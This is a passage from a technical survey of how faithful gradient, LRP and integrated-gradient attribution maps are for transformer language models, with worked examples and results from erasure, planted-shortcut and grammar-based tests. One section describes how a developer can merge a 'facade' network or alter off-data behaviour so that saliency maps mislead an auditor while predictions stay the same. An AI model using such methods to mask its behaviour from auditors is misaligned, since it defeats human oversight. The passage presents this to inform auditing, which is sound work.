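| Activation g(z) | g(z)/z | g(z)/z |
| Attention weight × value | True for the value, zero for the weight | Half the true one for each |
| Softmax in attention | Not needed | True |
| Query × key | Not needed | Half the true one for each |
| Normalisation | Scale held constant | Scale held constant |

(Ali and colleagues originally kept the true derivative for activations.)

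LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, documentation for the AttnLRP software, works through a feed-forward block with the Swish activation. LRP replaces the slope of Swish with Swish(z)/z, which equals sigmoid(z). At z = −2 the replacement is 0.119, but the true slope is −0.091, so a small rise in z lowers the activation. An LRP score can therefore have the wrong sign for the effect of a small edit, even when the scores sum exactly to the current output.

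For ReLU, g(z)/z is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which is the true slope. So in a ReLU network without products, LRP with ε = 0 is the same as gradient × input if biases keep their shares. This is why the two ReLU networks had equal scores when biases kept their shares. In transformers, LRP alters the derivatives of products and smooth activations, which breaks the chain rule, so the result can depend on how the code divides a function into operations.

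Because of this equivalence, a program can compute the whole map in one ordinary backward pass. Arras and colleagues' implementation of AttnLRP was 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT-base as one that computes relevance explicitly at each layer, and about 1.6 times as fast on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Researchers also use the altered derivatives to predict the effects of changing internal activations.

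But models with identical gradients can have different LRP scores, so the formula does not make LRP a measure of the gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages the absolute LRP scores of a forecasting model and uses the result as a stand-in for the average squared gradient, assuming that one rises with the other. That assumption therefore cannot hold for all models.

### The order of multiplication

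*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP can give different maps to models that behave alike, using the product of three numbers. At x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, the output is 24. If a program computes (x₁x₂)x₃, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to x₃ and splits the other half equally between x₁ and x₂, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), the scores are (12, 6, 6). Both programs compute the same function, with the same gradient, and leave-one-out gives 24 to every factor in both cases.

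Achtibat and colleagues derive a general rule that avoids the problem in this example. It splits relevance equally among all N factors of a product, so treating x₁x₂x₃ as one operation gives (8, 8, 8), the same scores as IG from a baseline of zeros. The problem arises when the code multiplies in two steps, because the rule then divides relevance twice.

Attention contains such a nested product. In linear attention, which omits the softmax, the output is QKᵀV, where Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values. A program can compute this as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). The first order gives a quarter of the relevance to the queries, a quarter to the keys and half to the values. The second gives half to the queries and a quarter each to the keys and values.

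This can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Suppose the second token has query q = 1. The first token has key 2 and value 4, and the second has key 1 and value 2. The output is 1 · 2 · 4 + 1 · 1 · 2 = 10.

| Order of multiplication | Score of the first token | Score of the second token |
|---|---|---|
| (QKᵀ)V | 6 | 4 |
| Q(KᵀV) | 4 | 6 |

You et al. measured the effect in a small linear attention network. They trained it on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, until it reached 85% accuracy, and then ran the same weights with each order of multiplication. The correlation between the two AttnLRP maps averaged 0.79, compared with 1 for IG and leave-one-out.

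However, invariance did not lead to agreement with leave-one-out. IG's mean correlation with it was −0.37, while AttnLRP's was 0.07 with one order and −0.07 with the other. You et al. divided each map by its sum before comparing them. This leaves a correlation unchanged if the sum is positive but reverses its sign if the sum is negative, so the minus signs should be read with some caution.

### Skipping the softmax path

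Most transformers have a softmax between the two products, so the program cannot change their order. You et al. therefore tested the softmax rule differently, by comparing AttnLRP with the conservative variant, which sends no relevance through the softmax. They used BERT-base models trained to classify short film reviews from the SST dataset and long ones from IMDB. For leave-one-out, they masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit.

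| Mean correlation with leave-one-out | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but hardly changed it on IMDB. You et al. suggest that this is because the tokens in long reviews are more correlated with one another. They attribute the lower correlation with the softmax included to two features of the softmax rule. The rule assigns relevance to evenly spread attention, although that is only the default behaviour. It also uses the slope at the current input, which can miss the large effect of removing a token completely.

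The experiment does not isolate the softmax, as the paper acknowledges, because the conservative variant also sends all of a head's relevance to the values instead of half. Information that reaches the output through attention so keeps its full weight relative to information that stays in the residual stream. Either change could explain the gain on SST.

Switching one layer at a time also gives mixed results. On SST, skipping the softmax in only the last six of the twelve layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than skipping it everywhere. You et al. conclude that the middle and later layers cause most of the error. But on IMDB, skipping it in only the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20, and skipping it in the first seven raised it to 0.30. Their conclusion therefore fits the short reviews in SST much better than the long ones in IMDB.

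Leave-one-out is a doubtful standard for long reviews because another token can often supply the same evidence as the one removed. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively and compared removing the highest-scored tokens first with removing the lowest-scored first. A larger gap between the two results means that the scores better separate tokens the model needs from tokens it does not. On IMDB the gap was 3.14 for leave-one-out, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for the conservative variant. On SST, AttnLRP had the largest gap, 0.83 against 0.79 for the conservative variant. Using a similar measure, Achtibat et al. found AttnLRP clearly better than the conservative variant on Llama 2, by 10.93 to 7.85, in predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. Low agreement with leave-one-out therefore does not show that a map is useless, and neither variant is better in every test.

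### Models built to mislead

To mislead an auditor, a developer only needs a model that agrees with the original on the inputs people use. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a second network, called a facade, to have nearly constant outputs but large gradients on tokens of their choice, such as "the" and other common words. They then merged it with a working language classifier. The predictions barely changed, but the facade's gradients overwhelmed the classifier's, so saliency maps highlighted irrelevant words. The method worked on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

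In the same year, Anders and colleagues proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that, for any classifier, another exists that behaves the same on the data but has an arbitrarily different gradient map. Real data occupy only a thin part of the input space, so a developer can change the gradient by changing how the function behaves just outside that part. They propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points in directions in which the data vary.

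Text leaves even more room, because no prompt lies between two token embeddings. With integer embeddings, as in the earlier sine example, a developer can change the gradient at every token without changing any output there. Integrated gradients are open to the same trick. The models

x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 4x₂ · sin²(πx₁)

agree at every pair of integers. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the first has IG scores of (1, 1) and the second has (−1, 3), because the path crosses points where they differ. Leave-one-out gives (1, 1) for both, since it only compares outputs at integers.

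These examples do not violate implementation invariance, because the models are different functions and the gradient describes each one correctly at points that no prompt reaches. However, models that treat all actual prompts alike can still receive different maps, and most auditors are concerned with how a model treats actual prompts.

Later work found that an attacker can sometimes alter the maps without changing the model. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) made small changes to texts that kept the predicted class but greatly altered the maps, including for transformer classifiers. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than a manipulated model, because the predicted class is a coarse description of behaviour and an edit may legitimately change which words the model uses.

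### Ordinary trained models

Wang and colleagues deliberately trained their facade, so its existence does not show that normal training produces anything similar. Normal training may not prevent it either, because the loss depends only on outputs at real prompts. Experiments would have to measure how far gradients between embeddings depart from the effects of real edits. But because such models exist, a gradient map alone is poor evidence for someone who receives a model from a developer with a reason to hide something.

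The dependence on multiplication order is also limited. Two people who run the same LRP code on the same model get the same map. You et al. proved the violation for linear attention and only suggest that standard attention may have it too. But ordinary models contain other nested products. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router multiplies the output of a feed-forward block by a weight w, and inside many such blocks a gate a multiplies another quantity u. A program can compute w(au) or (wa)u. If each multiplication splits relevance equally between its two factors, the router gets half of the relevance in the first case and a quarter in the second, although the parameters and the outputs are the same.

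Some researchers might want a method to distinguish models that produce the same outputs in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the model's reasoning process, so if one network memorises a table of sums and another adds, maps of their internal computation should differ. But changing the order of multiplication by regrouping w, a and u does not justify a different map, because it changes nothing the model has learned. Shifting all the logits equally does not justify one either if the map is meant to explain the probabilities.

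An auditor comparing two versions of a loan model can rule out some of these causes by running both through the same attribution code and attributing the difference between the approval and rejection logits. If the income score still doubles, the auditor can raise the income on real applications and compare how much each version's approval probability changes.

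## Tests that delete or keep tokens

An auditor can test a relevance map by changing the input and checking whether the change in output is consistent with the map. With text, the easiest changes are deleting some tokens or keeping only a few. Researchers commonly use these erasure tests to compare attribution methods because the tests need only a ranking of the tokens and the model's outputs.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two curves

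Let f(x) be the probability of the predicted class for a text x. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores in 2020 that use the k highest-ranked tokens:

comprehensiveness(k) = f(x) − f(x without the top k tokens)

sufficiency score(k) = f(x) − f(the top k tokens alone)

If the map identifies the tokens that matter, deleting them should lower the probability a lot and keeping only them should lower it very little. High comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score are therefore good.

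A deletion curve plots the probability as one deletes tokens from the highest-ranked down. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds tokens in the same order. With n tokens and probabilities s₀, …, sₙ along a curve, the area under it is

area = (1/n) · Σ (sₖ + sₖ₊₁)/2, summed from k = 0 to n − 1

A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

In an invented example, a sentiment classifier gives "dull plot but great acting" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Map A ranks the tokens in the order great, acting, but, plot, dull.

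| k | Text without the top k | Probability | Top k alone | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dull plot but great acting | 0.90 | (empty) | 0.50 |
| 1 | dull plot but acting | 0.40 | great | 0.90 |
| 2 | dull plot but | 0.15 | great acting | 0.95 |
| 3 | dull plot | 0.10 | but great acting | 0.95 |
| 4 | dull | 0.10 | plot but great acting | 0.95 |
| 5 | (empty) | 0.50 | dull plot but great acting | 0.90 |

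At k = 1, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and the sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. The deletion area is 0.29 and the insertion area is 0.89. The deletion curve rises at the end because the last token deleted, "dull", was evidence against a positive review.

Map B swaps the top two tokens. If the text without "acting" has a probability of 0.85 and "acting" alone has 0.60, then comprehensiveness at k = 1 falls to 0.05 and the sufficiency score rises to 0.30. The areas become 0.38 and 0.83. Map A scores better on all four measures, but the two maps delete the same tokens from k = 2 onwards, so the whole difference comes from k = 1.

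### What a good sufficiency score leaves open

Map A's sufficiency score of zero means that the model gives the same probability for "great" alone as for the full sentence. The score does not show that the map determines the model's behaviour, which is what "sufficient" meant earlier.

Deleting tokens from a five-token sentence can produce 2⁵ = 32 texts, counting the full sentence and the empty one. Map A's two curves use ten of them. Another model could have the same map and the same ten probabilities, and still give a different answer when only "but" is deleted. For a sentence of 20 tokens, the curves cover 40 of about a million texts. They also don't cover replacements, such as "fine" for "great", or any output other than the one probability.

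These tests also ignore the sizes of the scores. A map that assigns "great" 51% of the total and "acting" 49% gets the same result as one that assigns them 99% and 1%. A good deletion curve therefore doesn't support an auditor's conclusion from a map that income matters twice as much as years of employment.

### Results on language models

In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025) compared gradient-based maps with a method of the same name that needs no gradients. The method applies the classifier's output layer to each token's final vector, takes the logit of the predicted class, and multiplies it by the length of the token's input embedding. They fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), DeBERTa and BERT on four tasks, including sentiment in film reviews (SST-2) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI). They deleted tokens for Llama 2 and replaced them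 with a mask token for the other two models.

The table gives average confidence drops over different shares of tokens. DecompX, a method designed for models like BERT, splits each internal vector into one part per input token and carries the parts through the layers.

| Method | Llama 2, SST-2 | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comprehensiveness (higher is better)** | | | |
| Random ranking | 0.256 | 0.245 | 0.361 |
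| Gradient | 0.216 | 0.331 | 0.460 |
| Gradient × input | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.456 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.367 | 0.466 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.423 | 0.556 |
| DecompX | – | 0.574 | 0.585 |
| **Sufficiency score (lower is better)** | | | |
| Random ranking | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.362 |
| Gradient | 0.260 | 0.178 | 0.250 |
| Gradient × input | 0.230 | 0.196 | 0.245 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.256 | 0.165 | 0.221 |
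| NormXLogit | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.381 |
| DecompX | – | 0.064 | 0.157 |

On BERT, the three gradient-based maps clearly beat a random ranking, though DecompX beats them by a wide margin. On Llama 2 with SST-2, all three have lower comprehensiveness than a random ranking. The scores for random rankings give a rough estimate of the noise in these comparisons. Deleting a random 30% of tokens is the same as keeping a random 70%, so a random ranking should get nearly the same average on both measures. On DeBERTa with MultiNLI, the two averages are 0.445 and 0.416, so a gap of about 0.03 may be noise. By that standard, the gradient and IG do somewhat worse than random on Llama 2 with SST-2, but the difference for gradient × input is too small to judge. All three beat random on Llama 2 in a question-answering task (QNLI), so the failure is not general.

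The two measures can give conflicting results for the same map. On MultiNLI with BERT, NormXLogit beats IG on comprehensiveness but does worse than a random ranking on sufficiency. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that it picks out tokens that matter through their context, which is lost when only those tokens are kept. If so, comprehensiveness tests which tokens are necessary and sufficiency tests which are enough by themselves, so neither measure can replace the other.

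Huang and Chan (2026) ran similar tests on newer models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Their deletion curves show how often the predicted class flipped, not how its probability changed, so a larger area is better. On Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three classification datasets, integrated gradients (IG) scored 0.245, gradient × input 0.265 and last-layer attention weights 0.276, compared with 0.231 for a random ranking. The order depended on the dataset. On the long IMDb reviews, IG scored below random (0.169 against 0.177), while on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, gradient × input scored above attention (0.296 against 0.239).

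*LibraGrad* attributes the weakness of gradient-based maps for transformers to gradient imbalances, which keep the contributions of inputs and biases from adding up exactly to the model's output. But a map whose contributions do add up exactly can still mispredict the effect of deleting a token, as the frozen attention head showed.

### One change, three metrics

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, so the same tests apply. Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, modified TransMM, a method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients. The modification uses a sparse autoencoder to raise or lower the attention given to each patch, depending on whether the features active there push the model towards its predicted class. Šula tested it on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural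 images, using three metrics:

- **Faithfulness Correlation** replaces random sets of patches with a baseline value and correlates the total score of each set with the change in output.
- **Pixel Flipping** is the area under a deletion curve.
- **SaCo** divides the patches into equal groups by score and replaces one group at a time. For each pair of groups, it checks whether the group with higher scores has the larger effect, giving more weight to pairs whose scores differ more. The result lies between −1 and 1.

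| Metric | Improvement over TransMM across the datasets |
|---|---|
| SaCo | 10.5% to 34.8% |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 9.7% to 43.0% |
| Pixel Flipping | 1.8% to 10.8% |

The modification improved every metric on every dataset, although on two of the datasets only two of the three improvements were statistically significant. No single number shows how much more faithful the maps became, and percentage changes depend on how a metric is constructed. In the invented sentence, moving from Map B to Map A multiplies comprehensiveness at k = 1 by ten, but lowers the deletion area by 24% and raises the insertion area by only 7%.

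The metrics also test different things. Deletion curves remove patches cumulatively, so almost nothing else is left in the image by the time they reach the lowest-scored patches. SaCo avoids this by testing each group of patches on its own but, like leave-one-out, can miss redundant evidence. Šula cites measurements in which SaCo correlated only 0.18 to 0.22 with the more conventional metrics, which correlated 0.48 with each other on average.

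Improving a map on one metric can make it worse on another. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, a paper on the same method, reports results for a setting that controls how strongly the autoencoder changes the attention weights. On natural images, raising it from 5 to 20 improved SaCo from 0.384 to 0.426 and Faithfulness Correlation from 0.352 to 0.360, but worsened the Pixel Flipping area, where lower is better, from 8.14 to 8.52. The final settings were chosen using validation results on these same metrics, so the improvements partly reflect tuning towards them.

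### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to erasure tests is that they run the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Deleting words from a review can leave a fragment such as "dull plot but", which no reviewer would write. If the probability falls to 0.15, the missing words may have been the model's evidence, or the model may be reacting unpredictably to a broken sentence. The test cannot distinguish these causes, and the drop counts in favour of the map in either case.

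Soft perturbation deletes tokens at random, with probabilities set by their scores. In the version that Huang and Chan describe, each score is between 0 and 1. The sufficiency test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. The comprehensiveness test instead sets the embedding to zero with that probability. The result is averaged over many random samples and depends on the sizes of the scores, not just their order.

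This makes the test depend less on a few arbitrary deletions, but the model still receives unfamiliar inputs, because each embedding in every sample is either intact or entirely zero. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may differ from natural text.

They also use normalised scores, which divide the effect of a perturbation by the effect of setting every embedding to zero. This partly corrects for how sensitive a model is to missing input. Let P be the model's original next-token distribution, P₀ its distribution when all embeddings are zero, and P′ its distribution after the perturbation. H is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The scores are

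soft comprehensiveness = H(P, P′) / H(P, P₀)

soft sufficiency = max(0, 1 − H(P, P′) / H(P, P₀))

and higher is better for both.

Soft comprehensiveness can exceed 1, because removing part of a text can change the output more than removing all of it. In the invented sentence, deleting "great" moves the probabilities from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.40, 0.60), a distance of 0.39. An empty text gives (0.50, 0.50), a distance of 0.32, so the ratio is 1.21. On BoolQ, one of Huang and Chan's two main models averaged above 1.5 for every method, including random scores. Partial masking changed the output more than removing all the evidence did, which suggests the objection still applies.

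### Keeping the same number of tokens

Huang and Chan's main concern is a different flaw in the soft tests. A method with larger scores keeps more tokens in the sufficiency test, so it can do better just because the model sees more of the text. On IMDb with Llama, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while IG kept 18 and got 0.089.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose the five tokens of the invented sentence have scores of 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.64 and 0.36. The original test keeps 1.12 tokens on average. With α = ½, the scores become 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. Their average is π = 0.4, so the test keeps two tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. Two maps now get the same result if raising one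 map's scores to a fixed power gives the other's.

With this correction, every method beat random scores on average sufficiency, on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The comprehensiveness results were much weaker. On one of these models, IG and random scores both averaged 0.499, and gradient × input was slightly lower at 0.493. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, random scores were highest at 0.377, followed by gradient × input at 0.372 and IG at 0.366. Even the methods that beat random scores did so mainly when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the task needs a lot of context or because the maps rank the top tokens wrongly.

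Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models. Two details weaken this result. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses based on its performance on the same metrics. On the model with the unusually high BoolQ scores, Grad-ELLM leads only because of that dataset. Without it, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55 and raw attention 0.57.

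Another version of the tests freezes the attention weights at their values for the original text. Gradient × input and the plain gradient did well on sufficiency in this version, but a real edit to an application would change those weights.

### Retraining and masking

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another reply, which is to delete the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new model on the altered images, and measure how far accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on incomplete images, a fall in accuracy is better evidence that the deleted pixels contained useful information.

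Retraining a model after deleting tokens tests the new model and the data, whereas the map explains the old model. If "great" and "acting" are each enough to predict the sentiment, a model retrained without "great" can learn to use "acting" and lose no accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on "great". The new model can also learn to predict the class from the pattern of deletions, a problem that tests with planted answers examine directly.

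Another option is to train the model being explained on masked inputs from the start. BERT is partly trained this way, because its pre-training replaces about 15% of the tokens with a mask token. But a test that masks 80% of a sentence far exceeds that rate, and ordinary fine-tuning uses no masks. Fine-tuning with masks can fill this gap, as can pre-training on heavily masked text.

### Agreement and validity

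Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the pre-training approach. They work at Guide Labs, the developer of Steerling-8B, the model that the paper describes. They define faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, and require two things:

1. **Agreement.** The change predicted from the map's scores differs from the observed change in the logit by at most ξ, for every intervention in the family. One has to compute the prediction without running the model on the altered input.
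2. **Validity.** The model's training covered the altered states that the interventions produce.

Whether a map passes the agreement test can depend on the family of interventions. In the invented sentence, deleting "great" lowers the probability by 0.50 and deleting "acting" lowers it by 0.05. (We use probabilities instead of logits here for simplicity.) These drops are the tokens' leave-one-out scores. Their sum predicts a drop of 0.55 when both tokens are deleted, but the actual drop is 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.1, the map fails agreement for any family that includes deleting both tokens together, even though it exactly matches the effect of every deletion of one token.

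Agreement is stricter than a good deletion curve because it concerns the size of each effect. It also makes the map nearly sufficient to determine the model's response to edits. If two texts have the same map, and the prediction depends only on the map and the intervention, then both observed changes are within ξ of the same prediction and differ by at most 2ξ.

Madsen and colleagues argue that the usual methods guarantee at most one of the two conditions, agreement and validity. Gradients can fail agreement when a whole word is removed, and replacing tokens with zeros or random words fails validity.

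### What Steerling-8B shows

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. During training, each token is masked with a probability that varies from 0 to 1, so the model is trained on both lightly and heavily masked text. A mask therefore has a learned meaning, and replacing a prompt token with a mask satisfies validity much better than replacing it with a zero embedding. However, the mask means "unknown word", not "no word". In "dull plot but (mask) acting", the model can partly guess the missing word, so the change in output measures the loss of the exact word given everything around it.

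Madsen and colleagues compute token scores using IG with the mask embedding as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the token seem to be states the model was trained on, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path that way. The points between are mixtures of the two embeddings, which no masked training text contains.

Whether the scores satisfy agreement depends on whether the other tokens also change along the path, which the published formula does not specify. If the other tokens stay fixed, completeness makes each score equal to the effect of masking that token alone, apart from the error of using a finite number of steps. If all tokens change together, as in standard IG, only the total is exact. It equals the change in the logit when every token is masked, but a single score can be far from the effect of masking that token alone.

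The model also has a layer that expresses each logit as a sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. Removing one concept's term from that sum changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution, so agreement holds with ξ = 0 for this edit. As Madsen and colleagues point out, the concept's name may still not describe everything the term contains.

The Steerling-8B paper reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. If independent tests confirm this, a model can be trained on masked inputs and still be useful for ordinary work, although the comparison does not isolate how the masking affects performance. The paper offers less evidence on faithfulness. Its four interpretability metrics all test the concept layer: whether it detects the right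 concepts, keeps named and unnamed ones separate, accounts for most of each logit, and links concepts to related words. None of them compares token scores with the effect of masking tokens. A simple test would be to mask one, two or ten tokens of a prompt and compare the change in the logit with the sum of the masked tokens' scores.

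## Tests with planted answers and student models

Erasure tests delete tokens from a text, and the model's output on the incomplete text may be unreliable. If researchers already know which tokens a model relies on, they can instead check whether the relevance map ranks those tokens first. They can also give the map to a second model and measure how well that model predicts the first model's output.

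### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, invented new tokens and inserted them into real texts. The label of each altered text then followed from the new tokens by one of three rules:

- **Single token.** The token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context.** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third special token is also present.
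- **Ordered pair.** Both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

They added these texts to two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, making each dataset 20% larger. They then trained BERT and an LSTM, a recurrent network, on the mixed data. Accuracy on new texts with the shortcut was at least 99.7%, so the models had learned to use it. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the other words did not help predict the label.

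These checks are weaker for the token-in-context rule. Every test text contains the third token, so a model that ignored it would still score 100%. Bastings and colleagues discouraged models from ignoring it by putting one special token alone into some training texts without changing their labels. Testing the model on texts that contain #0 without the third token would be a direct check.

Precision is the share of the shortcut's tokens that a map ranks at the top, meaning first place for a one-token shortcut and the first two places for a two-token shortcut. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations of dataset and rule. LIME here works by masking random sets of tokens.

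| Map | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of each token's vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector's entries | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

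(The integrated gradients rows explain logits, not probabilities.)

On BERT, the length of the gradient vector worked best. Taking the mean of its entries instead cut precision by more than half, because positive and negative entries cancel. On the LSTM, the gradient's length had a precision of 0.50 to 0.56 for the two-token rules, about what it would be if the map included only one of the two tokens each time. A good result for one model or rule did not carry over to others.

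On BERT, integrated gradients (IG) from a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient × input in all nine combinations, probably because BERT normalises its embeddings before the first layer. Multiplying every embedding in the input x by α hardly changes the output, so the gradient at αx is 1/α times the gradient at x. Every point on the path from zero then gives the same ranking as the input, so averaging over the path doesn't change the ranking.

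Bastings and colleagues used one training run per model, so small differences may be noise. Their shortcuts are also unusually easy targets, since one or two tokens decide the label. The test shows whether a map would expose such a shortcut, but not whether it correctly ranks the words of an ordinary review, where the evidence is spread across more words.

### A network built by hand

A network trained on data with a planted rule may not use all of that rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a test that scored maps against all the relevant objects would have failed a map that correctly ignored the centre.

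They therefore set a network's weights by hand. The network identifies the most common of several target colours in an image. For each target colour, three groups of units check whether a pixel's red, green and blue values match the target's. Each group outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and another unit computes ReLU(sum − 2), which is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. By construction, only the pixels in the coloured patches matter, and they all matter equally.

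IG failed the test with a black baseline, the default in many applications, and passed with the background colour as the baseline. This difference comes partly from IG's formula, which multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With the background colour as the baseline, every background pixel scores exactly zero, whatever the network computes. Still, the result shows that a slightly wrong baseline can spoil a map. DeepSHAP, an approximation to SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

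Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to test erasure metrics. They made a second version that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might respond to altered images. They ranked attribution methods by each metric and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answer. The table shows the rank correlations. Sensitivity-N compares the total score of a set of pixels with the effect of removing those pixels.

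| Metric | Predictable network | Unpredictable network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar inputs made every metric less reliable, and the insertion ranking became useless. But insertion and deletion agreed only moderately with the known answer even when the network was predictable, so something besides unfamiliar inputs also makes them less accurate. Zhang and colleagues used only convolutional and simple feed-forward networks, so the size of the effect may differ in transformers.

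### A word chosen by grammar

For an ordinary language model, we can use grammar to infer which word should matter. In "The letters in the drawer are", the verb is plural because "letters" is plural. Arras and colleagues built a test from about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences. Each has at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, like "drawer", so a model that relied on the nearest noun would usually get the verb wrong. They used a parser to identify each verb's subject and computed relevance maps for the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form ("are" minus "is").

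They tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, which chose the correct form for 92% to 97% of the sentences. They evaluated maps only for these correct predictions, using four measures:

- **Pointing game** is the share of sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scored tokens belongs to the subject.
- **Mean reciprocal rank** averages 1/r, where r is the rank of the subject's highest-scored token. If that token ranks second, the sentence scores ½.
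- **Relevance mass accuracy** is the share of all positive scores that falls on the subject.
- **Per-token accuracy** counts a token as correct if it belongs to the subject and has a positive score, or lies outside the subject and has a zero or negative score.

The table shows mean reciprocal ranks. LRP here is the conservative variant. ALTI-Logit splits the logit among the model's blocks, then traces the contributions of the attention blocks, but not the feed-forward blocks, back to the input tokens. Arras and colleagues did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT.

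| Map | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
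| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

The random scores are lower for BERT because its inputs are longer. BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb masked, while the other models receive only the words before the verb.

The best method depends on the model family. ALTI-Logit leads on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, while AttnLRP and the plain gradient perform similarly on BERT. Arras and colleagues could not explain these differences. Gradient × input is no better than random on GPT-2 small and only slightly better on Llama. The plain gradient, which uses the length of the gradient vector, does well on BERT in this test, as it did with planted shortcuts, but is close to random on Llama. On the pointing game, it scores 0.283 on the smaller Llama model, compared with 0.884 for AttnLRP and 0.241 for random scores. Arras and colleagues did not test IG, because a user without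 a known answer has no way to choose its baseline.

Per-token accuracy was a poor measure. The gradient's length is almost always positive, so nearly every token counts as part of the subject, and its accuracy on BERT is 0.041, far below the 0.500 for random scores. AttnLRP also scored below random on all six models, even though it ranked the subject well.

### Does the model use that word?

High accuracy despite the misleading nouns suggests that the models use information about the subject's number. But in "These letters in the drawer are", a model could get the number from either "these" or "letters", and BERT can also use words after the verb, such as "their". If a model relies mainly on "these", a faithful map will give the subject a low score and therefore do badly on this test.

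This makes relevance mass accuracy hard to interpret. Its highest value for any method and model is 0.407, so even the best map places more than half of its positive score outside the subject. Some of that outside score may be error, and some may correctly credit other words. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human-made answer keys applies here, because grammar determines which verb is correct but not how a model finds it.

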